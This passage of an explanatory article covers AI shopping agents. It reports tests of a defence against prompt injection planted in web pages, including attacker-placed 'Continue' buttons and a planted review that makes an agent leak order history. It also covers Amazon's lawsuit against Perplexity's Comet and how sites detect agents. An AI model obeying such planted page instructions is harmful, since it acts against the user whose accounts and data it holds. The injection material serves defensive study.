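To test the design in the worst case, Iqbal told the model to obey planted instructions. On altered copies of 1,091 real pages, a conventional agent that read the whole page planned to follow 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planning stage, and each could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of the attacks that got through used the attacker's own element, such as a "Continue" button, which looks like a normal next step when the model sees it alone.

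INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent, and cost about twice as much. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds. A language model judged the plans and found only the conventional agent's plan suitable in 40 tasks (3.7%). No agent carried the plans out, so the share of tasks that would fail in practice is unknown. INTACT also cannot compare values in different elements, so it cannot, for example, find the cheapest kettle.

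INTACT treats whatever the shop's own server delivers as trustworthy. If the shop stores its customers' reviews there, the agent could click a link inside one without the harness first asking the user for consent. The limit on what each element can do would still apply.

The system would have interrupted only 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. In 58 of those, it would have asked about a cookie or consent dialog. Many people dismiss these dialogs without reading them, and they could start to do the same with requests that matter.

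### Can injection be solved, or only reduced?

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Seven months later, The Decoder was more hopeful after Anthropic reported zero successful attacks on Opus 5. Its article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result "a big deal" but noted that it held only with auto mode on.

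There is good evidence that an imperfect defence can be good enough for many purposes. Attacks developed by skilled people succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against Mythos 5 alone, but in none when auto mode was on. Criminals rarely get to practise against a product's exact defences, and the scans of public websites found few planted instructions.

But the earlier low rates rose once someone designed better attacks. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers got past 12 different defences that relied on training or detection. Small rates also matter because one planted text can reach every agent that reads the page. If a million agents each encountered one well-made attack in a year, a true success rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 hijacked agents. A test with 129 scenarios is too small to distinguish that rate from zero.

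The evidence so far suggests that developers can reduce injection but have not eliminated it. Layered defences may well be enough for an agent that compares kettles in a separate browser, where a successful attack could do little damage. They are a weaker reason to give an agent access to a bank account or a work mailbox, because nobody can recall leaked messages. For such accounts, limits that hold even when the model follows injected instructions are worth having, although they make the agent slower and less convenient. Anthropic similarly tells users that the risk is "not zero" and advises them to keep Claude in Chrome away from their financial accounts.

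## Whether websites may refuse agents that act for users

A user may be willing to let an agent use their shopping account even if the shop objects. Courts have only begun to decide whose wishes prevail, and the main case so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its Comet browser.

### Why a shop may object

Agents can cost a shop more to serve than people do. Someone who wants a kettle may look at two pages of search results, but an agent that writes its own code can open all sixty pages in a few minutes, and the shop pays for the servers that deliver them. Shops also have older reasons to block automated visitors. Fraudsters use software to test stolen card numbers, and resellers use it to buy up scarce goods. Legitimate agents that look like ordinary customers make this fraud and bulk buying harder to spot.

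Amazon's lawyer set out the company's objections in a letter to Perplexity, Kaba (2025), *Demand to Cease and Desist*. The letter cites reports that attackers could use prompt injection to steal data through Perplexity's Comet browser. Later tests of the browser support this concern. Amazon also objects that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

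The letter does not mention advertising, but Amazon has a lot of money at stake there. It earned $68 billion from ads last year, around 10% of its total revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent told to find the cheapest steel kettle has little reason to click on a sponsored one.

Amazon's best argument, which doesn't depend on its motives, is that a company offering to buy things from other businesses should identify itself, and each business should be free to decline. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson makes this argument by comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

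### Why users and developers want agents admitted

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*. The customer is already allowed to log in, compare products and pay, and is only using software to do it faster. Shops do not normally choose their customers' browsers, screen readers or password managers. An agent may also let someone who finds a mouse hard to use shop without help.

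A shop that can refuse agents can use that power to keep out competitors. Perplexity described Amazon's suit as an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and was developing "Buy For Me", which lets people buy from other brands inside Amazon's app (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025).

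The digital rights group EFF and the Knight First Amendment Institute both filed briefs in the case. EFF argues that large companies too often use anti-hacking law to bully newcomers that make useful tools. The Knight Institute is concerned for journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study online platforms.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a browser, which belongs to the user, or like a delivery company, which is a separate business. Comet has features of both, because it runs on the user's computer but Perplexity's servers determine what it clicks.

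### From the first warnings to the injunction

According to Kaba, Perplexity was placing Amazon orders for its users in November 2024 through a small number of accounts it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

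Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). To win its CFAA claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

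On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Search Engine Journal. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had kept using Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop.

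The injunction would have barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction during the appeal, so it never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*).

### Why the user "accessed" Amazon and Perplexity did not

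On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. Their decision focused on "access" rather than authorization, the focus of Judge Chesney's ruling. The Supreme Court had already defined access to a computer as entering the system itself or a part of it, such as a file or folder.

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) divides the court's reasoning into two questions. On the first, the judges found that Perplexity's own computers had not accessed Amazon's, because only the browser on the user's machine contacts Amazon.

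The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used the agent as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, so the word cannot refer to the agent itself. The judges held that the agent is the tool of the user, who decides whether to visit Amazon and what to do there. They did not think Perplexity entered the computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

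The second step is less obvious. During the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could also be described as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in, according to a news story on Stockopedia. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

The judges also preferred the narrower reading because the CFAA imposes criminal as well as civil liability, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access was unlawful, customers who had asked Comet to buy something might be guilty of helping Perplexity break the law.

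Two earlier cases had pointed in different directions:

| Case | What the software did | How it reached the site |
|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's systems contacted Facebook directly |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | A browser extension collected data that Meta had sent to the user | The user's browser |
| *Perplexity* | An agent navigated Amazon and placed orders | The user's browser |

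Facebook won the first case. In the second, a trial court found that the extension did not access Meta's servers. Comet's agent does more than that extension, but the judges gave more weight to how the requests were routed.

The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Customers who got a worse deal through Comet would blame the agent they had chosen to use, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The judges wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

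### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling addresses only whether Amazon was likely to win under two laws, based on the evidence available before trial. It does not give agents a right to enter websites. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open claims based on contract or tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

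A website can achieve much the same result with a contract claim as with a hacking claim. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

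The developer of a differently built agent could also lose a case under the CFAA itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that the legal risk is higher if an agent has greater autonomy or if its developer's servers contact the website directly. Those servers do contact the website directly when the agent runs in a cloud browser.

Developers now have an incentive to run agents in the user's own browser because that design is safer for them under anti-hacking law, even though it is more dangerous for users if a prompt injection succeeds. The route a request takes also has little to do with Amazon's objection, since Amazon loses the same advertising either way.

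### The refusal to reconsider, and Meta's Muse

In August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, and that the judges had failed to defer to Judge Chesney's findings of fact (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, it could reopen the question of access. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

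The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users got a pop-up saying that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse stores such details securely and cannot see passwords.

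Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot. The Ninth Circuit's main reason for ruling in Perplexity's favour may therefore not help Meta if Amazon sues.

### How sites recognize agents

An online shop cannot refuse an agent it doesn't recognize. The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to give its name and version. The string is easy to fake because a program can put any text in it. Amazon wanted Comet's agent to identify itself this way, but Perplexity declined, and Amazon accuses Perplexity of presenting Comet as Google Chrome.

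Sites can also publish a robots.txt file listing the automated visitors they do not want. In November 2025, Amazon added to its file the program that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, along with OpenAI's search crawler (Modern Retail, 2025). The file isn't legally binding (eMarketer, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*), and it stops only programs that follow it.

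Sites look for indirect signs of automation in visitors that do not identify themselves. Requests may come from a data centre instead of a home, the browser may have unusual settings, or the visitor may open pages faster than anyone could read them. No single sign is reliable. Office workers can appear to connect from a data centre, and some disabled people use only a keyboard, so a strict filter will block real customers.

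An agent in the user's own browser is the hardest for a website to detect, because it has the same internet connection, cookies and browser as the user. Amazon complained that it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon had blocked Comet in August 2025, but the block lasted less than a day.

Many sites show suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Models that interpret images have made CAPTCHAs less reliable. An agent can also stop and ask its user to solve the puzzle. The solved puzzle then shows that a person is present, but not whether that person or the agent will do the shopping afterwards.

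Some companies sell browsers and internet connections that make automated visits look like ordinary ones, and some also solve CAPTCHAs. Their customers include businesses that check prices or test their own websites, but the services are also useful to fraudsters. Websites respond with better detection, and the services adapt.

A digital signature would identify agents more reliably. The agent's developer would sign each request with a secret key, and the site would check the signature with the matching public key. This is easiest for agents that run on the developer's servers, since a key stored on millions of home computers would soon leak. A valid signature would show which company runs the agent, but not what the user has allowed it to do.

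Better identification would not settle the dispute, because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. Developers have little reason to identify their agents while sites use the information mainly to block agents. A shop could give them a reason by admitting identified agents under limits, such as a maximum number of pages per minute or a confirmation from the customer before each payment.

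### Who is liable when an agent gets it wrong

It is unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, such as ordering ten kettles instead of one or sending a private message to the wrong person. The Ninth Circuit noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for what agents do. The court concluded that the user "accessed" Amazon, but it was interpreting that word in two anti-hacking laws, so its conclusion does not mean that the user must pay for the kettles.

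The shop can argue that the order came from the customer's account, through software the customer chose. The customer can reply that nobody asked for ten kettles and that the developer should pay for the agent's mistake. The outcome may depend on the developer's terms, the shop's returns policy and whether the developer was careless. The appeals court expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the agent's actions.

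The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to examine closely how much a developer does to help its users. The developer would become the one who legally acted if its help crossed a line that nobody has yet defined. Goldman compares two older cases. In one, a court held that the customers of a remote video recording service made the copies, because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software ticket brokers used, as Goldman understands the facts, to buy up scarce tickets.

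Users may also face legal risks. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue its customers if they, rather than Perplexity, accessed its site. Amazon could at least try to enforce its terms of service against them, though suing its own customers would be an unattractive way to keep agents out.

Prompt injection makes it even harder to assign responsibility. If an attacker plants a review that causes an agent to send a user's order history to a stranger, the attacker is plainly at fault but may be impossible to find. The user didn't intend the disclosure, the agent's developer may have warned of the risk, and the shop displayed the review without knowing what it would do.

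Settling any of these disputes would also require evidence of what happened. A wrong order can result from the model's mistake, a page layout that shifted before the click, or a false price on the site, and the customer's receipt looks the same in each case. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep old versions of their pages, including prices, along with transaction records, so that they can show what the site displayed. A user would need a similar record from the agent's side, including the page the model received and the action it chose.
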